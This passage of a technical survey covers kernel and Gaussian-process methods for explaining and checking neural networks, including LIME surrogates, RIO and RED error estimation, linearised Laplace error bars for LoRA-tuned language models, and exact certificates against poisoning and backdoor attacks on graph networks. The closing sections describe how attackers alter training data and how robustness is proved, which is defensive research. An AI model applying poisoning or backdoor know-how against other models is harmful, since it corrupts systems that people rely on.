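The difference matters when a network's output depends on the square of a feature and the input is at the minimum of that curve. The effects of perturbations on either side cancel out, so the feature's linear importance is zero. More perturbations only narrow BayesLIME's uncertainty around zero. Slack and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of perturbations grows, uncertainty about the importances vanishes, while the error term $\varepsilon$ converges to the mismatch between the linear model and the network. They suggest also reporting the error term as a measure of the explanation's quality.

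Neither quantity measures whether the network is right. The surrogate is fitted only to the network's outputs, and its variance measures uncertainty about that fit. If the network confidently misclassifies an input and all its neighbours, the surrogate can fit those outputs almost perfectly, with very little uncertainty. Estimating the chance of a mistake requires true labels, which can be used, for instance, to fit the GP to the network's past errors instead.

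### How large is the neighbourhood?

The mismatch can be substantial for real networks. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured it for a network with three hidden layers on five small datasets. They compared LIME with two other methods. LEMON also fits a linear model but draws its perturbations directly from the neighbourhood. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples like LEMON but fits a piecewise linear model. The table gives the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities, for a narrow neighbourhood and for LIME's default width of $\frac34\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

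| Dataset ($d$) | LIME, width 0.1 | LEMON, width 0.1 | HF-LIME, width 0.1 | LIME, default | LEMON, default | HF-LIME, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (9) | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Liver (11) | 0.089 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |
| Wine (13) | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Credit (15) | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
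| Breast cancer (32) | 0.219 | 0.115 | 0.085 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

At its default width, LIME had an error above 0.5 on two of the five datasets, which is worse than a surrogate that always output 0.5 could do. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this width is too large to count as local. At this width, better sampling accounts for most of the improvement, while making the surrogate nonlinear adds little and in one case makes the result worse. A more flexible surrogate such as a GP therefore does not make up for a badly chosen neighbourhood.

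Narrowing the neighbourhood improves the fit, but the explanation then describes how the network responds to smaller changes in the input. At width 0.1, these changes are tiny and may not be the ones a loan applicant or a doctor has in mind.

### Choosing the perturbations

Each query takes time or money, so several methods choose perturbations instead of drawing them at random. UnRAvEL picks the point that maximises the GP's standard deviation minus the distance from a target point near $x_0$. The target moves randomly at first and settles on $x_0$ as queries accumulate.

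Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, derive a rule for the Bayesian linear surrogate from information theory. They choose the perturbation that is expected to reduce the entropy of the coefficients the most. Adding a perturbation $z$ changes $V^{-1}$ to $V^{-1} + \pi(z)zz^\top$, which lowers the entropy by

$$\tfrac12\log\!\big(1 + \pi(z)\,z^\top Vz\big).$$

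The best choice therefore maximises $\pi(z)\,z^\top Vz$. The factor $z^\top Vz$ is large in directions that earlier perturbations have hardly covered, and $\pi(z)$ keeps the choice close to the input. BayesLIME uses a similar rule without $\pi(z)$, so it tends to pick distant points. The new method, EAGLE, needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500.

Like the variance of any GP with fixed settings, this rule does not depend on the network's outputs. EAGLE could therefore choose all its queries in advance, and it cannot query a region more because the network behaves strangely there.

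Chugh and colleagues tested stability by explaining the same input repeatedly and comparing the five most important features from each run. The score is the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means the lists always match.

| Dataset | Model explained | LIME | BayesLIME | UnRAvEL (GP) | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Random forest | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.501 | 0.802 |
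| German credit | Random forest | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.332 | 0.775 |
| Adult income | Random forest | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.276 | 0.822 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | Random forest | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.427 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.148 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 network | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.099 | 0.825 |

The GP was the least stable of these four methods on every dataset. In the two image tasks, the features are patches of the image, about 20 for MNIST and 50 for ImageNet. Two lists of five patches picked at random would score about 0.15 on MNIST and 0.06 on ImageNet, so the GP's lists for these tasks were hardly more consistent than chance. The GP was also the slowest method. With 500 queries on the reoffending data, it took 102 seconds per explanation, compared with 15 for BayesLIME, 8 for EAGLE and 0.1 for LIME.

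Saini and Prasad had found the opposite. Converted to the same score, their results were between 0.71 and 0.85 for the GP on three classification datasets and between 0.17 and 0.48 for LIME. Both papers use the adult income data and have Prasad as an author, so neither a different dataset nor a rival team's bias explains the conflict. The earlier tests used 100 queries instead of 500 and explained support vector machines. Their outputs vary smoothly, but a random forest's output is constant over small regions and then jumps. If UnRAvEL's queries crowd around the input, many may return the same value and leave the lengthscales almost undetermined. This could explain the results for the random forests, but not for the image networks. Even in the earlier paper, a GP with a linear kernel was more stable than the Matérn version on both regression datasets.

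BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME here, although Slack and colleagues had reported an average improvement of 53% using their own measure. The two methods give identical importances when they use the same perturbations, so any gain in stability has to come from choosing better perturbations. A stable method can still be inaccurate, since one that always named the same five features would score 1 for stability.

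### Finding the nearest different decision

A person refused a loan may care less about feature importances than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that the model classifies differently. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses a GP classifier to search for this input when the model returns only a yes or no and each query costs money.

A GP classifier passes a GP through an S-shaped function to turn its values into probabilities. This makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so ACE approximates it by a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. The mean of the underlying GP at a new point $x$ is then $\sum_i(t_i-\hat p_i)\,k(x,x_i)$, where $t_i$ is the model's output (0 or 1) at queried point $x_i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the surrogate's probability there. Like the attribution scores in the previous section, this is a sum of errors multiplied by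 similarities.

With $\hat p(x)$ for the surrogate's probability at a candidate $x$, ACE then looks for the point that minimises

$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert + \lambda\,\lvert\hat p(x)-\tfrac12\rvert,$$

plus penalties for changing many features and for straying far from realistic data. The constant $\lambda$ grows during the search, which pushes candidates towards the surrogate's decision boundary. Each new query goes to the point with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far, taking the GP's uncertainty into account.

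On eight datasets, ACE averaged between 54 and 78 queries per explanation, while BayCon, another surrogate-guided method, averaged between 772 and 3,730. ACE gives up some closeness to the original input in exchange for using fewer queries. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, ACE used 71 queries and found a counterfactual at a distance of 34.1. A brute-force search through increasingly large shells around the patient used 28,013 queries and found one at 5.5. ACE's answers are usually real counterfactuals because the search checks them against the model, but they may be far from the smallest change that would work. The benchmarks also used random forests, and the only neural network was one that distinguished handwritten eights from nines.

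### Shapley values with error bars

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the input features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ averages how much learning that feature changes the expectation, over every order in which the features could be revealed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

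The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

When the model is a GP, $v(S)$ is an average of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, and each $\phi_i$ is a weighted sum of such terms. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, use this to show that the Shapley values of a GP follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and derive its mean and covariance. Each feature's Shapley value therefore has its own error bar. In a model of breast tumours, two features had similar average contributions to one patient's prediction, but the model was much less certain about one of them.

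The variance of the Shapley values depends on the covariance between $v(S)$ for different sets $S$. Applying the Shapley formula to the variances of $v(S)$ shows which features the model's uncertainty comes from, but does not give the variance of the Shapley values.

A dataset with $d$ features has $2^d$ feature sets, so the housing data with 8 features has 256 and the tumour data with 30 has over a billion. Practical methods sample the sets, which adds a second kind of uncertainty. BayesSHAP, the Shapley version of BayesLIME, measures only this sampling uncertainty and treats the model as fixed. Chau and colleagues' GP-SHAP measures the GP's own uncertainty about the function, and a combined version adds the two variances. In the housing example, the sampling error was about the same for every feature, while the GP's uncertainty differed between features.

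A special kernel avoids the sampling. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, study GPs that are sums of separate functions, one for each set of features. With two features,

$$f = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

Each part averages to zero over the data, so that the parts do not overlap. If $v(S)$ is the sum of the parts that involve only features in $S$, the Shapley value of feature 1 is $\phi_1 = f_1 + \frac12f_{12}$. In general, the Shapley value divides each part equally among its features.

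There are still $2^d$ parts, but the kernel for each set is a product of one-feature kernels, so sums over the sets can be computed without listing every set. For example, given numbers $z_1,\dots,z_d$, the sum of $z_iz_j$ over all pairs is $\frac12\big((\sum z_i)^2-\sum z_i^2\big)$. Newton's identities extend this to larger sets, which reduces the work from exponential in $d$ to quadratic. This $v(S)$ equals the expected output given $S$, apart from the constant $f_0$, when the features are independent, but if they are correlated the two can differ, and so can the explanations.

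The methods in both papers explain GPs. To explain a network with them, one would first fit a GP to the network's outputs. The error bars would then cover the GP's uncertainty about the network's function, provided the kernel suits that function. Chau and colleagues also fitted a GP directly to explanations of a network. They used a standard approximation called DeepSHAP to compute Shapley values for a network trained to predict the progression of diabetes, then fitted the GP to 70% of these explanations. The GP predicted the remaining 30% more accurately than a random forest or a second neural network. Its uncertainty is about what DeepSHAP would output, so it can't be used to judge whether DeepSHAP's explanations are good.

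### When inputs have many dimensions

All of these methods become harder to use as the number of features $d$ grows. If the features are standardised and independent, two random inputs are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 gives them a similarity of about $e^{-d}$, which is 0.14 for 2 features and $2\times10^{-22}$ for 50. The lengthscales must therefore grow roughly as $\sqrt d$ for the output at one input to help predict the output at another. LIME's default width grows at the same rate and reaches 5.3 standard deviations at 50 features, so a neighbourhood wide enough to contain typical inputs is no longer local.

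A linear surrogate needs at least as many queries as it has coefficients. Chugh and colleagues prove that, for a network that really is linear apart from noise, EAGLE estimates the coefficients to within $\nu$ with probability $1-\delta$ after a number of queries of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa\,\nu^2},$$

which they describe as linear in $d$. The constant $\kappa$ measures how well the queries cover the least explored direction. But the proof also assumes that every perturbation has length at most 1, and $t$ such perturbations spread over $d$ directions can contribute at most $t/d$ to the least explored one. This forces $\kappa\le1/d$, so the guaranteed number of queries grows at least as fast as $d^2$.

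For images, the usual solution is to group pixels into patches and let each perturbation keep or remove whole patches. This reduces a 224 × 224 photograph to about 50 features, but the surrogate can then only describe how the network responds to missing patches. In Chugh and colleagues' tests on MNIST, explanations became less consistent when an image had more than 20 patches.

In its one image example, ACE used each of the 784 pixels as an input. It drew its starting point from a compressed version of the data and turned an eight into a nine after 59 queries. Finding one point across a boundary is much easier than mapping the boundary, and 59 queries leave most of the 784 directions unexplored. The altered digit shows one change that flips the network's decision, but there is little reason to think it is the smallest such change.

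## Checking predictions: errors, uncertainty and guarantees

A surrogate that imitated a network perfectly would repeat all of its mistakes, so checking the network requires additional information. Researchers can use kernel models to get this information in three ways: fit a GP to the network's errors on labelled data, use the network's gradients to find predictions that the training data left uncertain, or prove a property of an equivalent kernel machine and extend the proof to the network.

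### Fitting a GP to past errors

Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, proposed a method called RIO for networks that predict a number. It needs the network's outputs but not its parameters, and it leaves the network unchanged:

1. For each labelled example, compute the residual $r_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, the true value minus the network's prediction.
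2. Fit a GP to the residuals, using a kernel that compares both the inputs and the network's predictions,

$$k = k_{\text{in}}(x,x') + k_{\text{out}}(\hat y,\hat y').$$

3. Choose the scale and lengthscale of each part, and the noise variance, by marginal likelihood.
4. For a new input, add the GP's predicted residual to the network's prediction and report the GP's variance.

Suppose a network predicted 10 at $x = 0$, where the true value was 12, and 14 at $x = 2$, where the true value was 13. The residuals are 2 and −1. At $x = 1$ the network predicts 11. Both parts of the kernel are squared exponentials with scale 1. The lengthscale is 1 for inputs and 2 for outputs, and the noise variance is 0.5.

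| Training point | Residual | Input similarity to $x=1$ | Output similarity to 11 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$, prediction 10 | 2 | 0.607 | 0.882 | 0.853 | 1.271 |
| $x=2$, prediction 14 | −1 | 0.607 | 0.325 | −0.492 | −0.459 |

The contributions sum to 0.81, so RIO corrects the prediction from 11 to 11.81. The two training inputs are equally far from the new one, and a GP with only the input kernel would add 0.37. The output kernel raises the correction because the network's prediction of 11 is closer to 10 than to 14. The variance of the predicted residual is 0.87. An interval for the true value must also account for the noise, which raises the standard deviation to 1.17 and gives a two-standard-deviation interval from 9.5 to 14.2.

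If the network had fitted both training values exactly, the residuals would be zero and RIO would never correct anything. Maximising the marginal likelihood would then keep shrinking the scales and noise, and the error bars with them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the GP can't help a network that has fitted its training data to zero loss. Computing the residuals on examples that the network did not train on solves this problem.

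They tested RIO on 12 regression datasets, with 100 random splits for all but one. They used a sparse GP, which summarises the data with 50 reference points, to handle up to several hundred thousand examples. RIO had a significantly lower error than the network on all 12 datasets and was the best method or tied for best on 10. The table gives the root mean squared error on four of the 12 datasets.

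| Dataset | Examples | Network | GP alone | RIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 2.30 | 4.42 | 1.46 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,505 | 4.82 | 3.59 | 3.07 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 0.691 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.21 | 4.68 | 4.08 |

The gains range from about 3% to more than a third. Both parts of the kernel contributed. On the yacht data, the error was 2.03 with the input kernel alone and 1.88 with the output kernel alone.

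Qiu and colleagues judged the error bars by negative log predictive density, which penalises a model for being wrong and for being too confident or too cautious. RIO was best or tied for best on 8 of the 12 datasets. They also report that, across six versions of the method, error and estimated noise variance rose together on 10 datasets. Each version has a single noise variance for the whole dataset, so this result doesn't show that RIO gives wider error bars to individual predictions that are less accurate.

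A larger test used a 121-layer network that estimates a person's age from a photograph.

| Method | Mean absolute error (years) | True ages inside the 95% interval | Inside the 90% interval | Inside the 68% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 7.43 | – | – | – |
| GP alone | 36.45 | 99% | 96% | 62% |
| RIO | 6.35 | 94% | 91% | 75% |

RIO's intervals contained about the expected share of true ages. The GP alone also had tolerable coverage, despite an average error of 36 years, because its intervals were very wide. Coverage therefore means little unless the intervals are also narrow. The GP's error was probably so large because it treated nearly all the variation as noise and fell back on a prior mean of zero, which suits residuals but not ages. The GP is therefore a weak baseline, since always guessing the average age would almost certainly have done much better.

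A small correction with a narrow interval shows that the network made small errors on similar labelled inputs for which it gave similar predictions. RIO cannot detect an error that is also in the labels. If annotators overestimated the ages of one group and the network learned to do the same, the residuals for that group would be near zero, and more data labelled the same way would only narrow RIO's intervals.

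### Predicting which classifications are wrong

A classifier has no numerical residual of this kind, so Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, created one. They give each labelled example a target of 1 if the network classified it correctly and 0 if not, then subtract the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its chosen class. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer has a residual of −0.9 and a correct answer has a residual of 0.1. A GP then learns to predict these residuals from the inputs and the full list of class probabilities. The method, called RED, adds the predicted residual to the confidence to score how likely the answer is to be right, without changing the answer itself.

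Suppose the network was 90% confident on ten very similar examples and classified six correctly. Their average residual is −0.3. If the GP roughly averages these residuals, a new input of the same kind gets a score of 0.6, which is the network's accuracy on such inputs.

RED includes the network's validation data when it fits the GP. This helps because a network may make almost no mistakes on its training data, and RED needs some mistakes to learn from. Qiu and Miikkulainen recommend setting aside some data that contains at least one error if the network makes no errors on the rest.

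The researchers tested RED on 125 small and medium-sized datasets with ten runs each. The main measure was average precision, which is high when the predictions a method ranks as most suspicious are wrong. Compared with the network's own confidence, RED was significantly better on 87 datasets and worse on none, with no significant difference on 35. The closest competitor was Trust Score, which checks whether the network's answer agrees with nearby training examples. RED did better than Trust Score on 53 datasets and worse on 16. Replacing the GP with Bayesian linear regression made the results significantly worse on 77 datasets and better on none, so the GP itself contributed to the gain.

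On image networks the improvement was smaller:

| Network and data | RED | Trust Score | Entropy of the class probabilities | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| WRN-10-4, CIFAR-10 | 52.5% | 51.2% | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 73.0% | 71.8% |

RED had the highest average precision in all three cases, but it beat the next best method by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. In these tests, every method received the network's logits in place of the image. RED must therefore give the same score to any two images with the same logits, even if the network is right about one and wrong about the other. Detectors that use the network's internal activations have more information.

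Far from the labelled examples, the kernel similarities approach zero, and so does the correction. RED then returns the network's original confidence, which is unlikely to do harm but leaves overconfident answers uncorrected. The GP's variance is more useful for such inputs. Qiu and Miikkulainen added random inputs to the test sets, with the same average and spread in each feature as the real data. The variance identified these inputs better than the network's confidence on 101 of the 125 datasets and worse on 9. It was also better at identifying photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with an average precision of 86.3% against 83.0%.

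The variance also beat the network's confidence on 122 datasets at detecting adversarial inputs, which are real inputs with tiny changes that make the network err. This is weaker evidence of security because the researchers designed the changes to give the network the highest possible confidence in a wrong answer, so its confidence could do no better than chance. They did not design the changes to fool the GP, as an attacker who knew about RED would.

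A high score with a low variance therefore means the network was usually right on similar inputs. Like RIO, the score does not protect against mistakes in the labels.

### Error bars from the network's own gradients

RIO and RED use general-purpose kernels, which may have a different notion of similarity from the network's. The linearised Laplace approximation builds the kernel from the trained network. *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (2024) traces it to work by David MacKay in 1992. For a network with one output, suppose that training minimised

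$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) + \frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is minus the log-probability of the correct target on example $i$. The penalty then corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the parameters with variance $1/\lambda$, and $e^{-L(\theta)}$ is proportional to their posterior density.

1. Expand $L$ to second order around the trained parameters $\theta_*$. The gradient is zero there, so

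$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta_*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_*)^\top H(\theta-\theta_*).$$

2. The posterior is then approximately Gaussian, with mean $\theta_*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.
3. Expand the network to first order, writing $J(x)$ for the row of output gradients at $\theta_*$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_*}(x) + J(x)(\theta-\theta_*).$$

4. A linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the outputs form a GP with mean $f_{\theta_*}(x)$ and covariance

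$$J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x')^\top.$$

The kernel combines the gradients at two inputs with the uncertainty in the parameters. A parameter adds to the variance only if it affects the output at $x$ and the training data did not determine it well.

In practice, $H$ comes from the linearised network, which gives $H = \sum_i h_iJ(x_i)^\top J(x_i)+\lambda I$, with $h_i$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared loss with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $h_i = 1/\sigma^2$, and a standard matrix identity turns the variance into

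$$\frac1\lambda\Big[\Theta(x,x) - k_x^\top(K+\lambda\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x\Big],$$

where $\Theta$ is the trained network's empirical NTK, $K$ its Gram matrix on the training data, and $k_x$ the list of similarities between $x$ and the training inputs. This is the GP posterior variance from the first section with $\Theta/\lambda$ as the kernel. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar equivalence for other losses, including those of classifiers.

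*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that the GP's mean is the network's own prediction. The surrogate has perfect fidelity at every input by construction, so its fidelity is no evidence that its variance is right. As with other GPs, the variance can be small where the network had plenty of data but is still wrong.

The penalty $\lambda$ matters a great deal, because it controls the size of the error bars. The usual way to set it, which *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) describes for language models, is to maximise an approximate log marginal likelihood,

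$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_*) - \frac12\sum_j\log\!\Big(1+\frac{e_j}{\lambda}\Big) - \frac\lambda2\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2,$$

where $e_j$ are the eigenvalues of $H-\lambda I$. The sum penalises a small $\lambda$ and the last term a large one. The formula uses only the training data and assumes that the approximation holds, so whether the resulting error bars match the errors on new data still needs testing. The bandit experiments in the section on infinite width had a related problem: gradient-based uncertainty was useful, but theory gave it the wrong scale.

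A network with $P$ parameters has a covariance matrix with $P^2$ entries. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), most practical versions therefore treat only the last layer as uncertain. These versions assign the same variance to any two inputs with the same final activations. They would probably miss a poisoned image that the last layer does not distinguish from a real deer, as in the backdoor experiment described earlier. Some specialised networks are small enough that gradients from every layer can be used. *AdaptNTK* (2026) does this for networks that predict the energy of arrangements of atoms, and uses the variance to choose which arrangements to add to the training data.

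### Error bars for language models

Most work on language models applies the approximation to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes the model as usual and then treats only the added weights as uncertain.

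Even this needs further approximations, which *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes. The method ignores correlations between layers. Within each layer, it represents the curvature as a Kronecker product of two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For the matrix $A$ in the example, a full covariance would have 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors have about 16.8 million. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these factors still use so much memory that Yang and colleagues had to compress them further.

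To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA computes the Gaussian distribution of the logits, draws samples from it, converts each sample to probabilities and averages them. If the logit for one of two answers exceeds the other by 3, the model alone gives that answer a probability of 95%. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the average falls to about 87%. With two answers, the average always stays on the same side of 50%, so the method can reduce confidence in a wrong answer but cannot correct it.

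The samples also help separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* uses mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the samples. If every sample gives 50%, the mutual information is zero, which suggests that the question itself is ambiguous. If half the samples give 0% and half give 100%, the average is again 50%, but the mutual information is at its maximum of $\log 2$, and more fine-tuning data could settle the answer.

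The main purpose of these methods is calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that pretrained language models are reasonably calibrated but often become overconfident after fine-tuning on a particular domain. Its method builds a sparse GP into the fine-tuning, with ordinary LoRA as a limiting case. In tests on common-sense reasoning, text generation and mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, it improved the probability assigned to the correct answers and kept accuracy competitive. It was also well calibrated when the test data differed from the training data. These results support using a GP during fine-tuning, but they are not direct evidence for Laplace-LoRA, which adds error bars after fine-tuning.

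Laplace-LoRA is still used as a reference method. The benchmark *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) includes it among methods for models that process both text and images. The main practical drawback of Laplace-LoRA is that every new prediction needs the gradients of the logits as well as the logits. This is manageable for a multiple-choice question, but much less so for free text, where the model chooses each word from tens of thousands.

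Low variance in Laplace-LoRA means that the fine-tuning data left little room for changes in the added weights to alter the answer. It does not measure errors in the frozen weights. If the model learned a falsehood in pretraining and the fine-tuning data never contradicted it, the surrogate's mean includes that falsehood.

### Where the linear approximation fails

*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the linearised version is often better calibrated than sampling parameters from the same Gaussian and running the full network with them. It also notes that the linear approximation can be poor far from the training data, where people most want to know that a prediction may be unreliable.

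A network with a single weight, $f(x) = \tanh(wx)$, shows how this can happen. Suppose the training inputs lay near zero and the weight has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At $x = 5$, the mean weight gives an output of 0.9999. The gradient with respect to $w$ is only about 0.0009 there, so the linearised standard deviation is about 0.0005. Yet under the same posterior there is a 2.3% chance that $w$ is negative, which would make the output negative too. The linearised standard deviation does not reflect this possibility because it depends only on the gradient at the mean weight.

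The gradients of a ReLU network, by contrast, usually grow with distance from the origin, so its variance tends to grow too. The nonlinearity therefore partly determines how the error bars behave far from the data.

Like influence functions, the Gaussian over the weights describes only one of the loss's low-error regions. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the Gaussian can be inaccurate where the loss curves sharply. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) states that the derivation also assumes training reached a minimum of the penalised loss, which may not hold if training stopped early.

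### Certificates against poisoned training data

Error bars are estimates, but some uses need a guarantee. In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters part of the training data to change what the network learns. A certificate proves that no attack of a stated kind and size could change a given prediction. This is hard to prove for a network because each possible attack leads to a different training run. For a kernel machine, a formula describes the result of training, so an optimiser can search over all the attacks at once.

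Two papers from overlapping teams use this approach. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) covers changes to the inputs, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) covers changes to the labels. Both focus on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. Only a few nodes have labels, which keeps the optimisation small.

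The certificates rely on an equivalence between infinitely wide networks and support vector machines (SVMs). It requires training with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-y_if(x_i))$ for labels of ±1, and a penalty on the output weights. The network then makes the same predictions as an SVM with its NTK as the kernel. For a test node $t$, the output is

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\alpha_i\,\Theta(t,i), \qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

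Training determines the weights $\alpha_i$ of the $m$ labelled nodes, and the constant $C$ limits the influence of any one node. The sign of $p_t$ gives the predicted class.

The case of flipped labels is simplest when $C$ is so small that every weight equals $C$. The prediction is then a vote weighted by similarity. Suppose four positive nodes have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to the test node, and two negative nodes have 0.3 and 0.2. Leaving out the common factor $C$, the output is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Flipping a label changes the output by twice that node's similarity, so the most damaging single flip, of the node with similarity 0.6, lowers the output to 0.3. The prediction stays positive, so it is certified against one flip. Also flipping a node with similarity 0.5 would lower the output to −0.7, so the prediction is not certified against two.

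With a larger $C$, each flip also changes the other weights. The optimiser must then choose the attack and account for the retraining together. Sabanayagam and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Write the attack as a search for the labels that push $p_t$ furthest towards the other class.
2. Replace "train the SVM on these labels" with the conditions that hold exactly when training is complete. For each labelled node, either $\alpha_i = 0$ and $y_ip_i\ge1$, or $\alpha_i = C$ and $y_ip_i\le1$, or $\alpha_i$ lies in between and $y_ip_i=1$.
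3. Rewrite these choices with yes-or-no variables, so that every remaining condition is linear, and give the resulting mixed-integer linear program to a standard solver.

If even the worst labels leave the sign of $p_t$ unchanged, the prediction is certified. The rewriting is exact, so if certification fails, a successful attack on the SVM exists.

Changes to the inputs are harder to handle because they alter the kernel. Gosch and colleagues allow an attacker to move the features of certain nodes by at most a distance $\delta$, and compute the lowest and highest value each kernel entry could then take. The solver can use any values within these ranges, including combinations that no real change to the features could produce. A certificate is still valid for the SVM, but the method may fail to certify a safe prediction. The method can also cover backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters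 the test node as well as the training data.

The ranges widen quickly when there are many features. For two vectors of length 1 with 384 coordinates of equal size, changing each coordinate by at most 0.01 can shift the inner product by up to 0.43. Gosch and colleagues compared their certificates with actual attacks and found the bounds were tight for small changes but looser for larger ones. They still obtained useful guarantees when the attacker could slightly alter the features of every labelled node.

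### What the certificates found

One experiment on flipped labels used a two-class citation graph with 20 labelled nodes. The table shows the average percentage of 50 test predictions guaranteed not to change under the worst set of flips, for a graph convolutional network (GCN) and for a fully connected network that ignores the links.

| Labels flipped (of 20) | GCN | Network that ignores links |
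|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.2% |

These figures come from a collective certificate, which assumes that the attacker must choose one set of flips for all test nodes. It proves how many predictions will survive but not which ones. If the attacker can instead choose the flips to target a single node, no prediction of any graph network in the study is safe from four flips. The right certificate therefore depends on whether the attacker is targeting one node or all of them.

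Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain why the GCN's figures level off between three and six flips. A few flips may be enough to make the model put every node in one class. Nodes already in that class would then keep their predictions, and changing those would take many more flips.

The results were much worse with more classes. On a citation graph with six classes and 20 labelled nodes per class, a GCN classified 66% of nodes correctly. Only 10.7% were both correct and certified against a single flip, and none were certified against two. The certificate is exact, so these failures reflect real weaknesses of the kernel machine.

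The main computational limit is the number of labelled nodes, because the integer program for flipped labels has three yes-or-no variables for each node. The collective certificates on the two-class graph took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues call it infeasible to check every attack individually beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for 20 labels, where at most four flips give 6,196 possible training sets, each needing only a tiny SVM. The integer program is far more useful for the six-class graph, where six labels can be changed in more than 50 trillion ways.

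### From the kernel machine to the network

All of these results are for infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, both papers say that with high probability the outputs of the network and the SVM differ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}.$$

The certificate carries over to the network if, for every training set that the attacker could produce, the worst-case output of the SVM is further from zero than this difference. But Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out the constant, so one cannot calculate how wide a particular network must be. The expression also shrinks slowly, falling only about sixteenfold as the width grows from 1,000 to a million. The explicit widths in the section on infinite width suggest that the width provably required could be far larger than that of practical networks, although they apply to a different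 loss and architecture.

A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that always gave the same answer would pass every test of stability, even if it was often wrong. The percentages in the table include both correct and wrong predictions that survive an attack. If the clean training data contains a mistake that both the network and the kernel machine learn, the certificate may prove that poisoning cannot remove it. The two certificates do not cover attacks outside their assumptions, such as adding or removing links in the graph.

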